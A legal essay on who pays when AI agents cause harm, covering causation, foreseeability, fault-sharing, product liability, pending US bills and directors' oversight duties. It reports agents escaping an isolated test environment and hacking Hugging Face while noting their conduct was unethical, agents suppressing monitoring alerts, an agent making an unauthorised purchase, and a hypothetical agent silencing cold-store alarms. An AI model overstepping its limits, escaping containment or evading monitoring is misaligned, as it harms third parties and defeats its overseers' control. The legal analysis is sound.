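Showing that the 13:00 change ruined the stock is not enough to prove the legal case, because a court asks whether the loss would have happened without the *breach*, which may not be the harmful step. Suppose the breach is the lack of an approval step. With one, the employee would have seen a request to raise the setting to 7 °C. If nobody had passed on the wholesaler's email, the employee might well have approved the request, and the stock would have spoiled anyway. The wholesaler has a better argument about the alarm, because a human who saw a temperature alarm in a medicine store would probably have gone to look. It still has to prove that the stock could have been saved at 13:51.

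Statistics can help when nobody can say what would have happened on the day. If approvals cut the yearly chance of a loss from 4% to 1%, they would have prevented three losses out of four. For a typical loss, the probability that the missing approval step made the difference is

(4 − 1) / 4 = 75%

which is comfortably more likely than not. The hypothetical reruns of Northgate's agent give a closer result. With the 5 °C limit in its instructions, the agent raised the setting in 40 runs out of 100 instead of 80, so the missing limit made the difference in (80 − 40) / 80, or exactly 50%, of the harmful runs. Without other evidence the wholesaler fails by the narrowest possible margin. Lawyers call this the "doubles the risk" test, since a breach has to more than double the risk before it becomes the likelier explanation. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), several justices of the UK Supreme Court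 were wary of deciding a case on such figures alone, and one reason applies here: the figures describe a population of similar events, and the court has to decide about one of them.

Herbosch compares the problem to medical malpractice, where nobody can be certain whether a patient would have recovered with proper treatment. Courts have long dealt with that uncertainty, which supports his view that AI does not require a new law of causation.

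Sometimes a careless cause and an innocent one combine to cause harm. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a steelworker fell ill after years of breathing silica dust, only some of it due to his employer's breach. He could not prove that he would have stayed healthy without that portion. The House of Lords held that he only had to prove it had made a *material contribution* to the illness, meaning a more than negligible one. The same reasoning would help the wholesaler if a worn door seal had been letting in warm air through nobody's fault, and the medicines had spoiled from the total time they spent above 5 °C.

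It would not help if the question were which of two separate events had spoiled the stock. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), a premature baby lost his sight, and the hospital's mistake was one of five possible causes. The House of Lords refused to assume that the mistake had contributed. Similarly, if the medicines might have spoiled either overnight or after 13:00, the wholesaler has to prove which.

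American courts relax the but-for test when either of two causes would have been enough alone to produce the harm. Section 27 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts treats each as a cause. So if the cooling unit had also failed at 13:00, Northgate could not avoid liability by arguing that the stock would have been lost anyway.

A later human decision can also break the causal link between a defendant and the harm. This matters most to developers. If the software supplier had told Northgate in writing never to let the agent silence alarms, and Northgate had let it do so anyway, a court could well hold Northgate alone responsible for the loss. The wholesaler's failure to check its own sensor is unlikely to break the link, because it did not create the danger, but it will reduce the damages.

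### How much a defendant must have foreseen

The Law Commission uses the example of a domestic robot to ask how specific a defendant's foresight has to be. While tidying a family's kitchen, the robot puts a cushion on a hot stove and starts a fire. The family will probably lose if liability requires the manufacturer to have foreseen that the robot would mistake a stove for a shelf, but they will probably win if foreseeing that a household robot might start a fire is enough.

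A rule that requires the precise failure to be foreseeable would excuse most accidents caused by agents, because agents are useful largely for finding solutions that nobody gave them. But if it is enough to foresee that a machine might do some harm to someone, the requirement would not exclude any defendant.

English courts ask whether the *kind* of harm was foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in. The vapour exploded and burned him badly. The House of Lords held the defendant liable because a child could be expected to burn himself on a lamp, even though nobody could have expected an explosion. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a cover fell into a vat of very hot liquid, and a minute or two later a chemical reaction made the liquid erupt over a worker. The Court of Appeal rejected his claim because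 a splash was foreseeable but the eruption was not. It is hard to see why the two cases were decided differently, and lawyers have argued about them ever since.

The American Restatement has a more useful test in section 29, which makes a defendant liable for the harms whose risk made the conduct careless. People keep robots away from stoves because of the risk of fire, so a fire is one of those harms even if the cushion was unexpected. If the robot had instead dropped the cushion and a visitor had slipped on it, the risk of fire would not make the defendant liable.

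Letting software silence temperature alarms at the cold store created a risk that goods would get warm and spoil, which is what happened. Northgate could argue that it foresaw damage at 15 °C but not at 7 °C. That argument is reasonable for the temperature change but weak for the alarm, because the people who set a temperature alarm have already decided which temperatures are dangerous. The developer of a general-purpose model has a stronger defence, because it can foresee almost any harm in general terms but hardly any specific harm. A court that has already doubted whether the developer owed a duty is likely to doubt foreseeability for the same reasons.

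### OpenAI and the Hugging Face intrusion

A much larger incident has brought these questions to court, although not in a negligence claim. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models left a test environment that was supposed to be isolated and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or break into another company's servers. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. Hugging Face detected and stopped it. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, when Hugging Face contacted it.

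Hugging Face did not sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for the agents' complete execution records and $100 million worth of computing power, and OpenAI had agreed to neither, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. Four nonprofits then sued in the San Francisco Superior Court. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they also rely on incidents involving other companies' models.

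| Date of complaint | Who is suing | Defendants | Legal basis | What they want |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29 September 2026 | Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group | OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation | Unfair competition, partly through California's computer crime statute | An injunction and legal fees |
| 12 November 2026 | Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX | Unfair competition | An injunction |
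| 16 November 2026 | The State of California | OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation | Public nuisance and unfair competition | An injunction, an end to the nuisance, surrender of profits and civil penalties |

California is asking for $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). No ruling had been reported in any of the three cases by early December 2026.

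LASST faces two obstacles that a negligence claimant would not. The computer crime statute applies to people who act "knowingly". *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST pleads both that the agents knew they had no permission and that OpenAI's staff either knew or were wilfully blind. If OpenAI did learn of the attack from its victim, actual knowledge will be hard to prove, and the case may depend on wilful blindness or on whether a court will count what the agents "knew". LASST must also show that it was itself injured. *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports LASST's argument that its staff diverted dozens of hours to briefing regulators and the public. That may be enough, because the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in *California Medical Association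 v. Aetna* (2023).

OpenAI calls LASST's suit "completely without merit". *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded to the state's suit by saying it was singled out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The company added that it has since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. In a negligence case, the point about other labs would suggest that OpenAI was no worse than its competitors, but it would also show that the danger was well known. Common practice is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs were caught in a storm without working radios, which would have picked up the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Hand still found the owners at fault because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible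 precaution.

If Hugging Face did sue in negligence, its best evidence of breach would be OpenAI's conduct in the weeks before the attack. California alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already got out of the test environment. According to LASST, agents had reached the internet by 26 May, and OpenAI took a compromised system offline on 5 July but resumed the tests on 7 July. The intrusion followed on 10 and 11 July. LASST also alleges that OpenAI ran the tests without the safeguards it builds into its public products. OpenAI may have had a good reason, since a company cannot measure what a model can do if safeguards stop the model from doing it. But even with a good reason, removing those safeguards would have required OpenAI to take more care with its other protections.

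Whether an event was foreseeable depends partly on how specifically it is described. OpenAI called this one an "unprecedented cyber incident", and California calls it "entirely foreseeable". Both could be right. Nothing quite like it had happened before, but people test hacking software in isolation to prevent break-ins. OpenAI has told the Attorney General's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. How much that proves depends on the dates, because OpenAI could have taken warning only from the incidents before 10 July.

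LASST also cites METR, a research nonprofit that investigated the attack and found that some agents described their conduct in their reasoning as "out of scope and unethical". Under existing law, this matters mainly because a company reading that reasoning might have stopped the attack. It would be among the most important facts in the case if courts judged the agents' own conduct.

Boone reports that OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. A deployer that now lets an agent control the alerts about its own behavior will find it hard to argue, if sued, that nobody could have foreseen the result.

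### Dividing the loss

Suppose a court finds three parties at fault for the spoiled medicines. Northgate gave its agent too much power and ignored two warnings. The software supplier shipped the agent with its ability to silence alarms already enabled. The wholesaler had a working sensor and did not check it. Judges set the shares without a formula, by considering how blameworthy each party was and how much its conduct contributed to the loss. Here the court assigns 60% to Northgate, 25% to the supplier and 15% to the wholesaler.

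| Party | Share of fault | Share of the $2.4 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Northgate | 60% | $1.44 million |
| Software supplier | 25% | $0.6 million |
| Wholesaler | 15% | $0.36 million |

The court reduces the wholesaler's damages by 15%, to $2.04 million, for *contributory negligence*, which means failing to take reasonable care of its own interests. Under an English statute of 1945, the reduction is whatever the court thinks just. A 15% reduction is in line with other cases. In *Froom v Butcher* (1975), the Court of Appeal suggested 15% where wearing a seat belt would have made a passenger's injuries less severe, and 25% where it would have prevented them. Northgate could therefore ask for 25% if it proved that someone watching the sensor would have saved all the stock.

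Most American states also reduce the damages, though many refuse to award anything to a claimant who was mainly to blame. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia keep an older rule under which any fault by the claimant usually defeats the claim. In those states the wholesaler could lose $2.04 million because it had not checked a sensor.

The claimant can usually collect both defendants' shares from either one. Where two defendants cause a single loss, English law makes each liable for all of it, after the deduction for the claimant's own fault. This is called joint and several liability. The wholesaler could demand the whole $2.04 million from Northgate, which could then claim a *contribution* of $0.6 million from the supplier under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. American states have similar procedures.

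A contract can change what the defendants owe each other. Suppose the supplier's terms limit everything it owes Northgate, including contribution, to $100,000. If the clause is valid, Northgate recovers $100,000 instead of $0.6 million, and its final bill is $1.94 million. If Northgate had also agreed to an *indemnity*, a promise to cover someone else's liability, for all claims arising from its use of the agent, the supplier could pass its whole bill to Northgate even though the court had found the supplier 25% at fault. Neither clause affects the wholesaler, which never signed the contract and can still sue the supplier directly. A deployer should therefore read the liability clauses before it buys an agent, when it may still be able to negotiate.

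### When one defendant cannot pay

The shares matter less once a defendant is insolvent, because someone else has to absorb what it can't pay. Under joint liability, the other defendant does. California applies this rule to financial losses such as the value of the stock. Australian states, for most claims about careless damage to property, and several American states make each defendant liable only for its own share, so the claimant bears whatever an insolvent defendant fails to pay. A few American states spread the missing share among the remaining parties, including the claimant, in proportion to their fault.

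The figures below are in millions of dollars and assume that the insolvent company pays nothing.

| Situation | Northgate pays | Supplier pays | Wholesaler bears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both defendants can pay | 1.44 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Northgate insolvent, joint liability | 0 | 2.04 | 0.36 |
| Northgate insolvent, separate shares | 0 | 0.60 | 1.80 |
| Northgate insolvent, missing share spread | 0 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
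| Supplier insolvent, joint liability | 2.04 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Supplier insolvent, separate shares | 1.44 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Supplier insolvent, missing share spread | 1.92 | 0 | 0.48 |

If Northgate is insolvent, the wholesaler's loss is five times as large under separate shares as under joint liability. Joint liability more than triples what the supplier pays, although its conduct is the same in each row. The supplier's right to contribution from Northgate is worthless, as is any indemnity Northgate gave it. A supplier that sells agents to small companies in places with joint liability is in effect guaranteeing those companies' debts to anyone they and the supplier injure together, so it has good reason to insist that they carry insurance.

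## Claims that need no proof of fault or knowledge

If Northgate is insolvent, the wholesaler will turn to the company that supplied the agent's software. Product liability may let the wholesaler recover without proving that the supplier was careless or knew of the defect, because liability depends on whether the product was defective. The wholesaler must still prove what happened and that the defect caused the loss.

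### The American tests for a defective product

Section 2 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability defines manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings. California and some other states also judge designs by what consumers expect.

| Defect | What the claimant must show | Where foreseeability comes in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturing | The product departs from its intended design | Not part of the test |
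| Design, judged by alternatives | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product is not reasonably safe without it | The risk |
| Design, judged by expectations | The product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a reasonably foreseeable use | The use |
| Warning | Reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product is not reasonably safe without them | The risk |

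As Petrin notes, even strict product liability includes elements of foreseeability. Only the test for manufacturing defects, which is whether a product departed from its intended design, avoids foreseeability. That test fits software badly because every copy of a program is the same, whereas a factory may turn out one cracked brake disc in 10,000. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, although OpenAI had designed it to ask before doing anything irreversible. The reporter could say that Operator departed from its design. OpenAI could reply that all copies of Operator shared the same weakness, which would make it a design defect.

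According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Herbosch proposes widening the manufacturing test to treat flawed training data as a manufacturing defect. A supplier that trained an agent on records that wrongly labelled genuine alarms as sensor faults would then be liable, however carefully it had checked the records. The claimant would still have to find the bad records and connect them to what the agent did.

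The wholesaler's better argument is about design. If the supplier shipped the agent with the power to silence alarms switched on, the obvious alternative was to ship it with that power off, which would have cost almost nothing. Spoiled goods are a foreseeable result of silencing a cold store's alarm. The argument closely resembles negligence, since both involve comparing the cost of a precaution with the risk it removes. The product claim helps most with proof. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a California claimant can show that a design caused the injury and leave the maker to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

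The supplier will probably answer that its agent is not a product. Haykel reports that American courts have usually classed standalone software as a service, which leaves it outside these rules. That may be changing, since UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites *Garcia*, the Character.AI case, in which the judge let a product liability claim proceed against a chatbot's developer. The paper also says that an AI system can change after release, so there may be no fixed design to judge. The wholesaler would therefore need to know which version was running at 13:00.

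Two other limits matter less here. Product liability does not normally cover purely financial loss, but spoiled medicines are damaged property, and bystanders can sue, not just buyers. Delaware, where Northgate is incorporated, is one of a few states that never adopted strict liability for products sold, but a court would more likely apply the law of the state where the medicines were. Northgate would not be liable under this kind of claim, because it used the agent but did not make or sell it.

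### The EU Product Liability Directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 settles the EU debate over whether software is a product by defining it as one, including AI systems and programs that run in the cloud. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business. The directive replaces rules from 1985 and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An agent released before that date stays under the old rules unless someone later modifies it so substantially that it counts as a new product, which can happen through a major update.

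A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after release. According to the directive's recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes. A developer will therefore gain little by arguing that nobody could have predicted the agent's particular action.

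The injured person can sue the manufacturer, a term that includes software developers, and the maker of a defective component, such as the model inside an agent. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative are also liable. A distributor can be liable if it fails to name one of these companies within a month of being asked. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can also be liable. Northgate probably would not become liable by adjusting the settings its supplier provided, but it might by removing a built-in temperature limit.

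The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. Only human beings can claim, and the directive excludes property or data used solely for professional purposes. The wholesaler fails on both grounds, because it is a company and the medicines were its trading stock. The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987, based on the 1985 European rules, also excludes business property.

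A patient would be in a much better position. Suppose a supplier releases a similar agent in 2027, the agent lets a store in Lyon get too warm, and a patient falls ill after taking a medicine stored there. She has no access to the supplier's test results, but under Article 9 she can ask the court to order their disclosure once she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. The supplier can also ask for relevant evidence from her. Article 9 applies only to the parties to the case, so she would need another procedure to get logs held by the store's operator.

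Article 10 leaves her to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the court must presume a defect in any of three situations:

- The supplier fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to produce.
- The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage.

If she establishes a defect and her illness is typical of what such a defect causes, the court also presumes causation. If a product is complex and proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her illness, is likely. Under the recitals, she does not have to explain how the AI system works to show this difficulty. The supplier can rebut any of these presumptions.

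A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. That defence fails if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update that was still under the manufacturer's control, as it usually is when the supplier runs the agent on its own servers. The manufacturer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. This makes foreseeability relevant again, but the supplier's own ignorance is no defence if the problem was discoverable. Published cases of agents exceeding their instructions will make this defence harder to use. Member states that excluded it under the old rules, as Finland and Luxembourg did, may continue to do so. A new exclusion can cover only specific categories of product, and must serve the public interest and be proportionate.

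National parliaments have until 9 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law, and a claimant has to check each country's progress separately. Germany's cabinet approved a bill for a new product liability act in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, a claimant cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. National judges must interpret existing law to match the directive as far as they can, and a claimant who still loses out may have to sue the state. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made claims based on fault easier to prove.

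### The case for wider strict liability

Some reformers would go beyond defective products and make AI companies pay for harm even if nothing was wrong with the system. Petrin gives three advantages: courts can skip the rules for attributing conduct to a company, they need not examine what any individual did, and victims have less to prove. On the last point, the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, writes that "Victims can't prove what they can't see." It compares developing frontier AI, the most powerful models, to blasting and storing explosives, which remain risky even with safeguards.

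Strict liability also changes who bears the risk that remains after a company has been careful. Desai argues in *'Strict liability'* that it would move risk from the public to the companies seeking to profit. Suppose that Northgate had installed the $2,000 temperature limit in the cold store, leaving a 1.5% chance each year of losing $2.4 million of stock, an expected loss of $36,000 a year. Suppose also that the agent saved $30,000 of energy a year compared with a thermostat that carried no such risk. Under negligence law, the owners of the stock would bear the loss because Northgate had been careful, and Northgate would keep $28,000 after paying for the limit. It would therefore profit from using the agent, even though the agent did $8,000 more harm than good each year. Under strict liability, Northgate would have to pay for the losses, so it would go back to the thermostat.

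Petrin replies that AI is not inherently dangerous and that its risks vary too much between uses for one rule to suit them all. An agent that sorts photographs, for example, poses very different risks from one that controls a chemical plant. He also doubts that strict liability for companies would be as efficient and fair as its supporters expect. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation claim over ChatGPT's output. Petrin reads such decisions as a refusal to make developers strictly liable simply for releasing systems they know can make mistakes.

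His reply counts against a universal strict liability rule, but he accepts that strict liability may suit particular applications. The harder problem is deciding which agents a narrow rule should cover. A rule based on how powerful the model is would cover a frontier model that orders groceries. Basing the rule on the application seems closer to the actual danger, since it could cover any agent that controls medicine storage, including one built on a small, cheap model.

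American law already makes people strictly liable for abnormally dangerous activities. Under section 20 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and must not be in common use. Running a refrigerated warehouse clearly does not meet this test. A developer's testing of agents that can break into computers might meet it if physical harm were the likely result, but stolen data would not be enough.

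Haykel discusses a different remedy, a no-fault fund that compensates victims without deciding who was to blame. It would pay them faster than a lawsuit, but it would do little to make agents safer unless companies with worse records had to pay more into it.

### Proposals in Congress

Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products (Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*), which would end the argument over whether they are services. Section 101, as reproduced on congress.wiki, would make a developer liable if the claimant proves that it failed to take reasonable care over the design. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* lists failure to warn, breach of express warranty and strict liability as further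 grounds.

The bill would also help claimants who cannot identify what went wrong inside the software. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that a court could infer a defect if the incident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and was not solely the result of other causes. Deployers would have more protection. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, they would be liable if they substantially modify a system or intentionally misuse it. Barnes & Thornburg says that even then they could seek dismissal if the developer is available and solvent.

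Hawley's later bill with Senator Murphy, the AI Agent Accountability Act, deals only with hacking. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent, which is hard to find when an agent acts on its own. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the bill would make a developer liable if it failed to implement reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. This is a form of negligence, although it would carry criminal penalties.

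Representative Lori Trahan's draft, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act (Targeted News Service), is the only one of the three that is mainly about strict liability. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

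| Proposal | Who would be liable | For what | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) | Developers, and deployers that substantially modify or intentionally misuse a system | Harm from careless or defective design, missing warnings or broken warranties | Introduced September 2025 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators that know their agent will recklessly cause hacking damage, and developers without reasonable safeguards | Hacking by agents, with civil and criminal liability | Announced 1 October 2026 and reported as introduced |
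| CLAIM Act | Developers | Harm that their agents cause to third parties, even if the developer was careful | Discussion draft, released 7 October 2026 |

None of them had become law by early December 2026. Another discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act of March 2026, would give deployers as well as developers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

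### Whether existing law is enough

The Trump administration says Congress does not need to pass new rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, think existing liability laws would be more effective. Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". His statement fits strict liability and Trahan's draft better than it fits current law, under which a creator usually pays only if it was careless or its product was defective.

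Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, and yet "no one could be liable under current law." Suppose a well-tested agent, told to finish a calculation quickly, breaks into a hospital's servers to borrow computing power. The hospital loses three days of bookings, but no equipment is damaged and no patient is harmed. The hacking statute does not apply because nobody intended the break-in. A negligence claim fails because the developer and the deployer were both careful, and a product liability claim fails because the loss is purely financial.

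Petrin may be right that such gaps are rare, but his argument depends on the victim being able to find someone's mistake. Developers that get better at following standard precautions will leave fewer mistakes to find, though their systems may still cause harm. Weil (2026) argues in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* that the law should be changed so that AI companies are held responsible for their systems' conduct.

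### The cold-store claim under each regime

| Regime | Claim against the software supplier | Claim against Northgate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US product liability, most states | Possible, if the court treats the agent as a product and finds its design defective | None, since Northgate did not make or sell the agent |
| EU directive | None: the claimant is a company and the stock was business property | None, for the same reasons |
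| Abnormally dangerous activity | None | None |
| AI LEAD Act | Good, if a company may sue | Only for substantial modification or intentional misuse |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | None, since nobody's computer was hacked | None |
| CLAIM Act draft | Probably the best, if the final text covers damaged goods | None as a deployer |

The AI LEAD Act's wording leaves it unclear whether companies can sue. The heading of section 101 refers to harm to a "business or consumer", but the committee's summary lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals among those who may sue. If companies can sue, the wholesaler might not need to hurry, because the bill would apply to any case filed after it became law, including one about an earlier loss. Barnes & Thornburg expects objections to covering earlier losses on grounds of fairness and due process.

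The wholesaler's useful strict claims are all against the supplier. They help if Northgate cannot pay, but if the supplier is insolvent, the wholesaler has to prove that Northgate was careless.

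## Whether the directors are personally liable

If Northgate has to pay the wholesaler, its stockholders bear the cost and may want the directors to repay the money. A claim against the directors is separate, because a director's liability depends on what that director did or failed to do. A court can find that Northgate was careless without finding that anyone on its board was at fault.

### Who can sue a director

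The wholesaler usually can't hold the directors personally liable. Directors are not liable for a company's wrong merely because they sit on its board, so a victim has to show that a director personally took part in it. A director who read about the two earlier alarms and told staff to leave the agent's powers unchanged might count as having taken part. In England the victim must often prove knowledge as well. The UK Supreme Court held in *Lifestyle Equities v Ahmed* (2024) that directors who cause their company to commit a wrong share its liability only if they knew the essential facts that made the act wrongful.

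Directors owe their duties to the company, so the company is the natural claimant. But the board controls the company's lawsuits and rarely votes to sue its own members. A stockholder can therefore sue on the company's behalf in a *derivative suit*, and any money recovered goes to the company. If a court set Northgate's share of the loss at $1.44 million, as in the earlier example, its claim against the directors would naturally start from that sum.

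Delaware law makes these suits hard to start. The stockholder must first ask the board to sue, or show that at least half the directors could not consider the request impartially, usually because they face a substantial likelihood of liability themselves. The complaint must give specific facts, which the stockholder must find before the ordinary exchange of evidence begins. A stockholder with a proper purpose can inspect company records, but since March 2025 the statute has mostly limited inspection to formal documents, such as board minutes and papers given to directors, and an agent's action log is not one of them. Northgate's stockholders would probably see the risk report that listed "no incidents" long before they saw the log that contradicts it.

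Insolvency can change who benefits from a claim against the directors. A bankruptcy trustee takes over the company's claims, and creditors of an insolvent Delaware company can also sue on its behalf. If Northgate could not pay what it owed the wholesaler, the wholesaler would have an interest in such a claim after all. In some countries a regulator can also act against directors. For example, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) can ask a court to fine them and ban them from managing companies.

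Northgate is incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law governs its directors' duties wherever the cold store is. A similar company incorporated in England or Australia would be subject to English or Australian law, and both set a stricter test.

### Delaware's oversight duty

The duty takes its name from *Caremark* (1996). Caremark, a healthcare company, had paid about $250 million after the authorities accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. Its stockholders argued that the directors should have prevented this. Chancellor William Allen approved a modest settlement and wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them the information they need. He also called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win (Ervine 2026, *Duty of Oversight*).

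In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach and said that directors breach the duty if they completely fail to set up any reporting system, or if they have one but consciously fail to monitor it, which includes ignoring red flags. The case concerned AmSouth, a bank that paid $50 million after its staff failed to report suspicious transactions. The system had failed, but the bank had compliance staff who reported to the board, so the directors were not liable.

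Both branches require bad faith, which means that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Part of the reason is that Delaware has, since 1986, let a company's charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Most large companies have such a clause, called an *exculpation clause*. *Stone* classed a failure of oversight as disloyalty, so the clause does not cover it, but the stockholder has to prove far more than carelessness.

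### Boards that heard nothing

For years almost every oversight claim failed, but *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) was a turning point. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received test results showing listeria in the company's plants, but the results never reached the board. Although the company had manuals, inspections and staff responsible for hygiene, the Delaware Supreme Court let the claim proceed because the complaint described a board with no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report problems. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the directors themselves had to make some effort to stay informed about it.

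Later in 2019 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's main business court, let a claim proceed against the directors of the drug developer Clovis, who allegedly ignored signs that the company was misreporting the results of its most important trial. In 2021 it also let a claim proceed against Boeing's directors in the first Boeing case, brought after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and the board did not discuss it regularly. The stockholders also alleged that the directors treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem, which supported a claim under the second branch. The case settled for $237.5 million, and Boeing agreed to create a safety committee and keep at least three directors with relevant expertise.

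A case against Meta's directors and officers got further. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of oversight* page describes it as perhaps the first oversight claim involving a public company director to reach trial in Delaware. The stockholders sought $8 billion, and the parties settled in July 2025, on the second day of trial.

### A board that heard a great deal

In August 2026 the judge who had allowed the first Boeing case dismissed the second. The second case followed an accident in January 2024, when a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet because workers had removed four bolts for a repair and nobody had put them back. Stockholders alleged that the board had ignored dozens of red flags, which they described over 95 pages. In dismissing the case, Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, gave three reasons why the red flags did not show bad faith.

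Many of the warnings concerned business risk, such as an inexperienced workforce and late parts. Directors have wide discretion over how much risk a business should take, but they may not choose to break the law, so a report of a legal violation is much stronger evidence against them than a report of a commercial difficulty. Other warnings never reached the board in a usable form. For example, directors knew that the aviation regulator had sent Boeing formal notices, but the complaint did not show that they knew the notices concerned missing records of removed parts. The rest, such as reports of debris left inside aircraft, had too little to do with the accident, which involved missing bolts.

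Zurn also accepted the defendants' argument that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is." Boeing's board discussed safety at every meeting, and its safety committee met at least 23 times in two and a half years. Treating each report as proof of guilt would encourage boards to ask for fewer reports.

That reason is persuasive, but the ruling is generous in places. Employees had been certifying production steps incorrectly, and managers told the board that the problem had not improved between 2021 and 2023 despite new training and tools. Zurn classed this as a continuing risk that management was working on, in effect a yellow flag. If directors hear three years in a row that a remedy has not worked, they have good reason to ask for a different one. Not asking may be careless, but it is hard to call it bad faith while management is still trying to fix the problem.

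Boeing's directors thus defended themselves in the second case with the reforms that the company had accepted in the first. In *TransUnion* (2024), directors also won dismissal after managers had assured them that the company was complying with a regulator's order. A board with a working system is fairly safe from liability even when it receives wrong information, as long as it does not know the information is wrong.

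### Officers who keep a warning to themselves

If the directors never heard the warning, officers who did may be liable. In *McDonald's* (2023), the Court of Chancery held for the first time that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight. The defendant was the company's global head of human resources, who allegedly ignored complaints of sexual harassment and harassed employees himself. Officers must watch for problems in their own area and report red flags upwards. If a red flag is serious enough, they may also have to report a problem outside their area.

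Officers still breach this duty only if they act in bad faith, but they are more exposed than directors to claims of carelessness. Since 2022, Delaware has allowed a company's charter to protect senior officers from such claims, but only from those that stockholders bring for themselves. If the company sues, or a stockholder sues on its behalf, a grossly negligent officer may have to pay.

The demand rule gives officers some protection in practice, because a stockholder cannot sue an officer on the company's behalf while the board can decide impartially whether to sue. The second Boeing suit named 13 officers as well as ten directors, and the claims against all of them failed once Zurn found that the board could decide impartially. An officer who hid a danger from blameless directors may therefore face the greatest risk from those directors, who can have the company sue.

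### Oversight of AI agents

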